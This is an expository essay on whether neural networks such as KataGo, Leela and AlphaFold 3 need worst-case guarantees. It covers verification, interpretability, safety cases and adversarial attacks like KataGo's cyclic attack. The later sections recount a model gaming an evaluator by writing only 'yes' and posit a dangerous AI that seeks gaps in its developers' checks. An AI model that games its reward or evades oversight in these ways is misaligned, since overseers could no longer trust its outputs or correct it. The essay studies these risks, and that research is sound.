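Small versions of the proposal already exist. VNN-COMP 2026 includes nine control tasks that each have a world model, a specification and a verifier. Two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds, describe the state of the system, and the verifier has to prove that a system that starts in a safe state always stays in one. Another problem, on drone stability, replaces the physical equations with a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. A proof would apply to that network, and someone would still have to measure how closely a real drone follows it.

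### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems have made computer-checked proofs much easier to write. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications. For each specification, the models had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. They succeeded on 82% of the problems in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The problems differ between languages, so the percentages can't be used to rank the languages by difficulty.

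AI can also write verifiers. One of these, Vibecheck, came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and none of its answers were marked incorrect. This is a good record, but it doesn't prove that Vibecheck is always right.

AI-written proofs would most directly benefit ordinary software with a clear specification. Someone could prove that the program behind a solved game follows the rules and searches correctly, which would remove the worry about systematic bugs in the checkers and Othello results. Nobody needs to trust the AI that writes such a proof, or even understand the proof, because another program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough for such a checker. People would still have to read the specification, because a program can provably meet a specification that leaves out something important.

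If proofs become easier to produce, it may also become practical to replace some neural networks with ordinary programs. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm works for all numbers, including those not in the training data. Unlike addition, though, KataGo's judgement of a whole-board position has no simple exact definition.

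A faster prover doesn't make world models more accurate or supply the missing definition of a correct protein structure. It also can't prove a false claim. An amateur has beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack, so no amount of computation will prove that the same version, at the same settings, is safe from it. Its developers would first have to build a program that withstands the attack.

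## Explanations of what the network computes

Verifiers can prove statements about small networks without an explanation of how those networks work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to identify the calculations inside a trained network that produce its outputs. If they found that a network picks the largest of four numbers by a method that works for any four numbers, they could trust it on lists nobody had tried.

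Researchers can partly explain what KataGo, Leela and AlphaFold 3 compute. An explanation is most useful for judging worst-case reliability when it reveals a failure before an attacker or an ordinary test does, but most of these explanations came after the failure had been found.

### KataGo's activations around rings

Once they had the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues looked for the part of KataGo's network that misjudges rings. They compared its activations, the numbers that each layer computes, on pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair contained a ring, which they broke in the other by recolouring one or two stones or moving a stone by one space, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

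The team also compared nine versions of the network on the same ring position. The last two had trained on rings, and their activations clearly differed from the others' starting at about layer 21. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels stood out. Each channel is a grid of values covering the board. Breaking the ring changed the same channels as training on rings did. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe, and it disappeared when the ring was broken in both positions.

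These channels are a good clue, but the team only observed them. To show that they cause the misjudgement, researchers would have to change the channels' values and check whether KataGo's evaluation improved. Wang and colleagues suggest this as future work and acknowledge that the root cause may lie in an earlier layer. They also knew where to look only because the attack had already shown that rings were the problem.

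The same paper describes a weakness that people found by thinking about the game. The team built a position in which Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by joining them. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect those two. When KataGo plays both sides, Black still loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the strategy is hard for KataGo because Black must follow it for many moves without a mistake. A hand-made position had helped inspire the project, so human reasoning pointed to a weakness before the trained attackers existed. But that reasoning required no analysis of the network's internals, and a real game would be very unlikely to reach such a position.

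### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Leela's network can suggest a move without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers future moves when doing so or relies only on patterns in the current position. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters (numbers set by training). It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention mechanism controls how much information each square receives from the others.

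The team started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of Leela could not. Each puzzle has one best line of play: a first move, the opponent's reply, and a third move by the original player.

For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly so that Leela preferred a different move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. In other tests they cut particular attention links. They measured the effect as the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that move.

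| Intervention | Fall in the log odds of the correct move |
|---|---|
| Replace activations for the square where the third move lands, in layer 10 | 1.88 on average, such as from 50% to 13% |
| Do the same for the most important of the remaining squares | 0.55 on average, such as from 50% to 37% |
| Cut one link from the third move's square to the first move's square | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
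| Cut the links that trace where the piece could go after the third move | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |

The "remaining squares" exclude the first move's square and the altered square, which would both matter even without look-ahead. The team also trained a probe, a simple model used to extract information from activations. It identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

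This is strong evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in these puzzles, but much of its behaviour remains unexplained. Jenner and colleagues (2024) don't give the exact algorithm, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the network considers alternatives and can look up to seven moves ahead, but this varies greatly with the position. The 2024 study also left out every puzzle that Leela got wrong, which is a more important limitation for judging worst-case reliability.

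### Correct moves that the last layer rejects

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined some of the missing puzzles. Its method skips the layers after a chosen point and converts the activations there into move probabilities, to show which move the network would play if it stopped there. Using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, the study found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and 8,648 "forgotten" ones, where an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not.

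Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention link also made the correct move less likely. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the network favored the correct move until the last processing step.

The rejected moves were mostly checks and captures, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. To test whether a preference for safe play was responsible, the researchers shifted the activations in one late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. They chose the size of the shift using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. With the same shift, the network solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten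 puzzles.

Besides undoing the final layer's mistakes, the shift let the network solve 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, but it also made the network fail 129 that it had previously got right. The shift seems to make Leela more aggressive overall, which helps in puzzles because the best move is often a sacrifice. Removing the last layer would be a poor fix, since the full network rated about 600 Elo points above the version without it in a tournament between layers.

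Leela's training objective doesn't seem to explain the errors. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits. Training would therefore have favoured that move if these positions had come up, but they probably never did.

Of the studies of these systems, this one comes closest to using interpretability to find a weakness before an attacker did. It revealed a kind of position, the winning sacrifice, in which the network often arrives at the correct move and then outputs a different one. But the study started from puzzles with known solutions, so an ordinary test would have found the same wrong moves. A simple check of Leela's outputs might also have revealed the problem, because in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after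 the move it chose. The study didn't show that an opponent could steer a game into such positions and win.

### How AlphaFold 3 uses related sequences

In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) recorded AlphaFold 3's activations at four stages for 400 proteins released after its training cutoff. They focused mainly on the activations for pairs of amino acids, which the model refines in a series of layers called the Pairformer.

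Linear probes recovered only some of the protein's structure from these activations. At the last stage, they explained about half of the variation in distances between amino acids, but only 9% of the variation in how exposed each amino acid was to water. They identified the local type of structure, such as a helix, 57% of the time. The activations may contain more information in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

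Feldman and Skolnick took the final pair activations from a nearly perfect AlphaFold 3 prediction and inserted them into runs on unrelated, badly predicted proteins. The model's distance estimates became much more certain, which is not very surprising because it calculates them directly from the activations that were replaced. Still, the result shows that the model can produce confident distance estimates for a structure unrelated to the protein it was given.

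Removing the alignment of related sequences had a much larger effect on accuracy, lowering the average TM-score from 0.94 to 0.54. Yet with just ten moderately different related sequences, AlphaFold 3 made predictions close to those it made from the full alignment, with an average TM-score of 0.92 between the two. Ten nearly identical sequences helped very little, and sequences from unrelated proteins didn't help at all.

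This helps explain why AlphaFold 3 often predicts the same fold after 40% of a protein's amino acids have changed. A new search for related sequences can still find the few varied ones that the model needs. Feldman and Skolnick also found that the insensitivity arises before the final step that generates coordinates. The internal activations changed little until the predicted structure did, and the change in activations had a correlation of −0.95 with the TM-score between the new and original predictions. Without the alignment, the activations changed much sooner as mutations accumulated, but by then the predictions were already poor, so this does not show that the model accounts for mutations better without it.

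The study also tested 46 pairs of structures from fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same shape for both members of a pair, with an average difference of only 2.0 Å in the regions that should differ. Its internal distance estimates were noticeably less certain in those regions, while its pLDDT confidence fell only from 82 to 77. The distance estimates might give users a better warning, though these averages don't show how reliable a warning would be for any single protein.

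Earlier studies had found both problems by comparing AlphaFold's outputs with what should have happened. *AlphaInterp* mostly explains where they arise. It also implies that AlphaFold 3 will do badly on proteins without varied relatives, but researchers already knew that sparse alignments reduced its accuracy.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to test an explanation of a network is to see whether it makes it easier to prove how well the network performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they give the correct answer for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

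The networks work in a simple way. They pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to design calculations *C* that take a network *M*'s weights and give a lower bound on its accuracy:

$$C(M)\le \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbf{1}\{M(x)\text{ is correct}\}\right]$$

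where *x* is a list of four numbers chosen uniformly at random. The simplest calculation runs the network on every list. A shorter one uses the fact that if the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on lists that combine them. Even shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers alike. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the most harmful value.

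| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat small numbers alike | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and still gives a fairly tight bound. Gross and colleagues also found that bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations, in which a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short calculation.

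The bounds concern average accuracy, not the worst input. A guarantee of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers, while these networks actually give roughly 13,000. The bound also does not identify which lists fail.

Small unexplained errors make the method hard to extend to larger networks. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each with an independent error of about 1%. The errors will usually partly cancel, leaving a total of about 10%, but a proof that has no information about their directions has to allow for 100%. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer network. The main pattern in its attention weights was about 620 times as strong as the next, but when they approximated each of the underlying matrices separately, the possible errors multiplied until the bound was useless.

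### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to avoid this problem by giving up strict guarantees. Its heuristic explanations treat the unexplained parts of a network as random unless there is a known reason not to. This gives an estimate of the network's behaviour based on its weights instead of on test runs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes one version, which builds a statistical model of the activations in each layer.

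For example, suppose that a ReLU unit receives inputs *xᵢ* with weights *wᵢ*. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the unit's average output is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\sum_i w_i x_i\right)\right]=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{2\pi}}$$

Calculating this estimate doesn't require running the network. In later layers, the activations are only roughly normal, so the estimate also has to account for the most important departures from a normal distribution.

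In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of estimating network outputs better than random sampling can (*ARC progress update*). ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how difficult this is for trained networks. Some of the networks in it find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network that the researchers describe in detail has ten parameters and compares two numbers. They worked out that it can be wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal, and calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples to estimate the rate as accurately. The explanation also shows which inputs fail, which is what a worst-case test is meant to find.

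The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do, but found the others too tangled to explain and could not produce an estimate that matched random sampling. Leela's network has about 250,000 times as many parameters as this second network.

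The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had more success with untrained networks, whose weights are random. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports 2026 results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 weights. The method estimated the networks' average outputs more accurately than sampling did with the same number of operations, and sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth as many. It did particularly well on rare outputs, sometimes estimating probabilities of one in 100*N* to within 30% with about as much computation as *N* random runs.

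That would be very useful for finding rare failures, but this method ignores the kind of structure that training gives a network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects an estimator for trained networks to need extra "advice" about which patterns to track, updated at each step of training. The method also becomes less efficient in deeper networks, and it often runs slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the software. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* specifies random networks too.

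### When another mechanism takes over

An explanation can describe a network's usual behaviour perfectly and still miss its worst failure. Suppose that a network computes

$$f(x)=u(x)+g(x)\,h(x)$$

where *u* is the usual mechanism, *h* is another one, and *g* is a switch that is zero on ordinary inputs. If *g* is zero on every input that researchers study, *u* accounts for all the behaviour they see, and removing *h* changes nothing. An attacker who finds an input that turns on the switch gets a completely different output. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation from ordinary activations has the same blind spot.

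Effect sizes in interpretability experiments are usually averages over some set of inputs, like win rates. Jenner and colleagues measured look-ahead in puzzles that Leela solved, and their results were correct for those puzzles. But someone who concluded that the network would play the moves it found by looking ahead would have been wrong on all 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

An explanation's level of detail also affects whether it reveals a flaw. "KataGo counts a group's liberties" could be accurate in almost every game without suggesting that anything was wrong. If Wu's local-rule hypothesis is right, a more precise description would be that KataGo passes a running total from stone to stone. Anyone who knew that could have asked what happens when the stones form a loop, and might have predicted the cyclic attack years before a program found it.

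The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes a tool for detecting hidden mechanisms by checking whether an output looks good "for the right reasons". In the example above, the tool would raise an alarm whenever *g* switched on, even if nobody understood *h*. It depends on explanations of trained networks that ARC can't yet produce. It might also miss KataGo's errors on rings because, if Wu is right, they come from the same counting rule that gives the right answer everywhere else.

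## Whether trust requires a worst-case guarantee

People use KataGo and AlphaFold every day without any guarantee that they will handle the next input correctly. Some writers on AI think a good record justifies this kind of trust. Others think more capable systems will need worst-case assurance, because one failure might be permanent and an opponent might cause it deliberately. Critics reply that no human expert could meet that standard. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different uses in mind.

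### Trusting a good record

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) defends trusting systems that their users don't understand. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, but gradually come to trust the device. Shen argues that to trust a system, people need to be able to run it on inputs of their choice, and that an explanation of its internals is neither necessary nor sufficient.

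Shen's view is more demanding than "a good record is enough". People always trust a system to do something in particular, which Shen calls a contract. A contract *C* states which inputs the system will meet, what it should do with them and what counts as success. The trust that a system *f* deserves is then

$$P(f\text{ fulfils }C\mid B)$$

where *B* is all the available evidence about its behaviour, including any proofs. "KataGo beats professionals in ordinary even games" and "KataGo never loses to an amateur who has studied its weaknesses" are different contracts. KataGo's record strongly supports the first, but the cyclic attack has refuted the second.

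A commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* compares AI with genetically engineered crops. The commenter says the public took some reassurance from thousands of years of plant breeding, not from understanding how the plants worked. No new AI system has a comparable record.

A commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* thinks the central question is how far people can trust complex systems that they can't analyse piece by piece. An airliner may crash if a few parts are missing, but when researchers disable part of a neural network, later parts often correct the error. The commenter therefore thinks adversarial examples (inputs chosen to make a network fail) are poor evidence of how robust networks are overall.

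In his essay, Soares argues that a good record may not carry over to the situation that matters most. Suppose a country tests a future dictator by letting him run a town. He may behave well because the townspeople can still remove him, which they couldn't do once he commanded the army. Newton's mechanics also had a long record of correct predictions, but a spacecraft navigating by it at close to the speed of light would go off course. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) makes the related point that people can never be fully confident how an opaque system will behave in a particular deployment.

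A simpler reply is that people mostly rely on these systems where mistakes are easy to find or reverse. A chess player who follows bad advice from Stockfish loses a game and can work out why afterwards. A crystallographer who starts from a bad AlphaFold prediction will usually find that it doesn't fit the X-ray data. Pacemakers are an exception, since a failure can be fatal, but no adversary is choosing heart rhythms to make them fail.

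Philosophers who defend computational reliabilism similarly distinguish belief from action. They hold that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if it is right most of the time. But according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, acting on a medical system's advice may require more, and people should still assess each recommendation.

### Failures that nobody can undo

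Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, works out when good average performance is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, and developers can retrain the system on its mistakes before anything irreversible happens. Suppose that a system makes *T* decisions, that any one of them can cost at most ρ, and that retraining lags *k* decisions behind. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what its users want, within a constant multiple of

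$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

This limit grows more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If a mistake costs at most $1, retraining lags by 100 decisions and the constant is 1, the limit on total loss over a million decisions is $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to one cent per decision. But if a single mistake could destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the limit provides no useful assurance.

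Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for simpler learning problems. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but says little can be proved about them. The Go experiments give mild reason to doubt his expectation, because attackers were still finding new versions of the cyclic attack after nine rounds of retraining. Retraining also helps only if someone can tell which decisions were bad, and Christiano warns that things could go badly wrong through thousands of small decisions, each too obscure for people to recognise as a mistake.

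Opponents create a separate need for worst-case assurance. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, points out that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often mix them up. How often a system fails is a good measure of risk only if nothing is searching for its failures. Shlegeris argues that a few dangerous networks among the many that training could produce are not much of a threat, because training doesn't search for them. But a dangerous AI that did emerge would look for gaps in its developers' checks, so blocking only some of its options would achieve little.

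The cyclic attack takes more than 100 moves that no ordinary player would choose, so it is probably rare in ordinary games. But it is wrong to call the attack far-fetched for that reason, because a program trained to beat KataGo could still find it.

Two of Shlegeris's other reasons don't require an opponent. One is that a method that works in the worst case also works in easier cases, which is why cryptographers assume that someone reads every message. The other is that many unlikely failures can together make it likely that something fails. If a project can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen.

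FAR AI's researchers are most worried about helper AIs. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), they rate the risk of exploitation as high when a helper's scores directly train the main system, and as low to medium when the helper only inspects the finished system. They give estimates, which they say are guesses, of a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never will. They would count the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if a trick permanently won an attacker 10% more in a trade. So even people who take worst cases very seriously don't necessarily demand zero exploitability.

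### How far the evidence from Go carries

Tseng and colleagues call Go a favourable setting for robustness. FAR AI's researchers point out that a Go program's whole purpose is to beat an opponent, while for most AI systems this is one of many aims. In *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (Scientific American, July 2024), Gleave concludes that if researchers can't fix the problem in Go, they are unlikely to fix similar ones in ChatGPT soon, such as prompts that get it to ignore its restrictions.

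That inference holds only if Go is easier in the relevant ways. Go has exact rules and few legal moves, but KataGo learned only from games against itself, whereas language models learn from a huge variety of human writing. FAR AI's researchers acknowledge that such broad early training makes image classifiers harder to fool. OpenAI's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 also suggest that Gleave was too pessimistic about known attacks, though the tests are weaker evidence about new ones.

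The commenter who played down adversarial examples also describes a clear case of one language model fooling another. The commenter was training a model to write text that would get a "yes" from a second model, the evaluator. The evaluator was more likely to answer "yes" if the text contained that word. The writing model first became more agreeable, then began every sentence with "yes", and finally wrote nothing else. Nobody had designed an attack, but training reinforced this behaviour because it raised the score. This is the failure that FAR AI's researchers expect from helpers, and it happened outside board games. However, it was easy to notice, and the commenter lists several possible fixes.

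Evidence of robustness in Go would carry over to other systems even less well. KataGo's losses are enough to refute the general claim that a sufficiently strong system is reliable in its worst case, but a Go program that no attacker could beat would show only that robustness is possible in one game with exact rules. For the same reason, the lack of a known trick against Stockfish is little reassurance about a language model.

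### "Superhuman" programs and exploitable people

The February 2023 discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* was partly about the word "solved". The post first described Go as "unsolved". Readers objected that "solved" has a technical meaning in game theory, and that nobody had solved Go in that sense. The author replied that AI researchers often use "solved" to mean that programs play better than people, but agreed to change the title.

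Wu described strong Go programs more exactly when he told Scientific American that they are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Gleave's team had begun to say "typically superhuman". Both phrases fit the results, and neither implies that a program can handle every position that a person can.

One commenter raised a harder objection about fairness, doubting that exploiting a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen would count as beating him. The post's author disagreed because chess players already use computers to prepare for opponents. The author argued that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning moves, so the computer would have to supply a general idea that the player could learn and apply, as a coach does. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit.

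The author accepted that some tricks wouldn't count as real wins, such as winning a chess game because two silly opening moves somehow gave Carlsen a stroke. The cyclic attack falls between such a trick and an ordinary win, since Pelrine needed strong Go skills to carry it out but used much the same plan every time. But who deserves credit for KataGo's loss makes no difference to someone who relies on it.

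Comparing these systems with people helps set a reasonable standard. FAR AI's researchers suggest that humans may have adversarial examples too, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and their brains are hard to inspect. The cyclic adversary trained on roughly a million games. A champion playing ten games a day would need about 270 years to provide that many, and would learn from the losses. Warwick Business School argues that everyday trust depends on people justifying themselves, responding to criticism and staying consistent, rather than on anyone understanding their neurons. A fixed copy of KataGo can't respond to criticism or learn from its losses, so the same attack will keep working against it.

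Requiring robustness can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. According to FAR AI's researchers, the best certified image classifier of 2022 correctly classified 84% of unaltered images, a level that ordinary networks had reached four years earlier. That loss of accuracy is worth accepting only for some uses.

### Conditions of use

To decide whether good average performance is enough, users can ask whether anyone chooses the inputs, whether errors can be noticed before they do harm, whether mistakes can be undone, and whether many copies of the system share the same fault.

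Selection doesn't require an enemy, as the searches for protein binders showed. In Christiano's formula, *k* and ρ depend largely on whether errors show early and can be undone. More copies make *k* larger. If 1,000 copies each make ten decisions a day, they will make 600,000 decisions during the 60 days it takes to fix a fault. Updates can quickly stop a known attack, as FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* notes, but the first people to meet a new attack will not yet have an update against it.

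Shared faults can make many copies of a system fail at once, even if the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose that each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail each day and almost never as many as 30. If they all have the same fault, there might be no failures on 99 days and 1,000 on the next. A hospital or an exchange could plan for ten failures a day much more easily than for 1,000 on a single day.

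Go programs do share faults, including their trouble with rings. A member of the team behind the cyclic attack notes that earlier programs had other common weaknesses, such as one in a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Targeted training had largely fixed those, which gives some support to people who expect it to do the same for the ring problem.

### An engine used to analyse games

Suppose a Go player reviews tournament games with KataGo. The opponents were trying to beat the player and had no reason to steer the games towards KataGo's blind spots. Some of KataGo's errors will still show up in the game record. If it rates a ring of stones as safe and the record shows their capture ten moves later, the player can see that it was wrong. An error in a line that nobody played is harder to notice, though the player can check by continuing the line or giving KataGo more visits.

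When KataGo misjudges a position, a player studying with it usually just learns a bad lesson, which they can unlearn. The main concern is faults that Go programs share, because thousands of players might learn the same misjudgement, and checking with another program might not reveal it. Even so, the damage is limited to some lost games, so KataGo's average strength is a good enough reason to use it.

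The answer changes if the player uses KataGo to prepare for a title match, even though the program and its weakness are the same. An opponent who knows this has a reason to look for an opening that KataGo misjudges and play it. The error would then show only during the match, and the result would stand.

### A predicted structure used to choose a drug candidate

Zakharova observes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers largely take AlphaFold's predictions at face value in further modelling, such as drug discovery, and that experiments come much later. A 2025 version of the paper nevertheless argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge. That may be right for typical predictions, but a chemist still has to decide how much money to risk on a particular one.

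Suppose a chemist uses a co-folding model to choose 20 molecules to make and test against one protein. If they are the top scorers from a computer search through millions, the model is probably wrong about some of them, but a laboratory test will usually expose a molecule that doesn't bind. If a wrong prediction makes the chemist reject a good molecule, the error is much harder to catch and may never be found, because nobody makes or tests that molecule.

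Most early mistakes waste time and money. Harm to a patient could be permanent, but further laboratory work, animal studies and clinical trials come first. Making 20 molecules protects the project well against separate errors but poorly against an error that all 20 predictions share. Suppose each prediction has a 55% chance of being right, as in the earlier example of unfamiliar complexes with high confidence scores. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 20 were wrong would be about one in nine million. But if the model has the wrong shape for the protein's binding pocket, all 20 could be wrong together.

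### Safety cases for the two uses

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes a framework for advanced AI based on an engineering method in which people list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences. It describes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the system is unable to cause a given harm, that controls around it would prevent the harm, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause the harm, or that people should defer to the judgement of credible AI advisers.

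Safety arguments based on inability and control were developed for catastrophic risks, but they also work for smaller ones. The case for using a network to review games rests mainly on inability, because a wrong evaluation of a finished game can't do much damage. The case for using one to choose molecules rests mainly on control, because laboratory tests and trials come between the prediction and a patient. Neither case requires a proof that the network never fails, which is the kind of assurance that guaranteed safe AI is meant to provide.

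| Part of the case | Reviewing games with KataGo | Choosing molecules with a co-folding model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A wrong evaluation costs the player some bad lessons and lost games | A wrong predicted structure won't by itself lead to a patient receiving a harmful or useless drug |
| Evidence | KataGo's record in ordinary games, and checks on rings and endgames | Accuracy on similarly unfamiliar molecules, and the error rates of the later tests |
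| Assumptions | Nobody chooses the positions to fool KataGo, and no important result depends on its answer | The later tests measure binding and harm directly, and nobody skips them because of a high confidence score |

Writing down the drug claim also makes clear that it covers patients but not good molecules that the chemist rejected. To support a claim about those molecules, the chemist would have to make and test some of the rejects. If 100 chosen at random all failed to bind, the zero-failure formula would put the share of binders among the rejects at no more than about 3%. With 10,000 rejects, that could still mean about 300 missed binders.

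The assumption most likely to fail is that the later tests are independent of the model. A chemist who gets a disappointing test result might use the predicted structure again to decide which part of the molecule to change. If the structure is wrong, the next molecule will probably be based on the same mistake, and the chemist may conclude that the protein is a poor target for drugs when the prediction was the problem.
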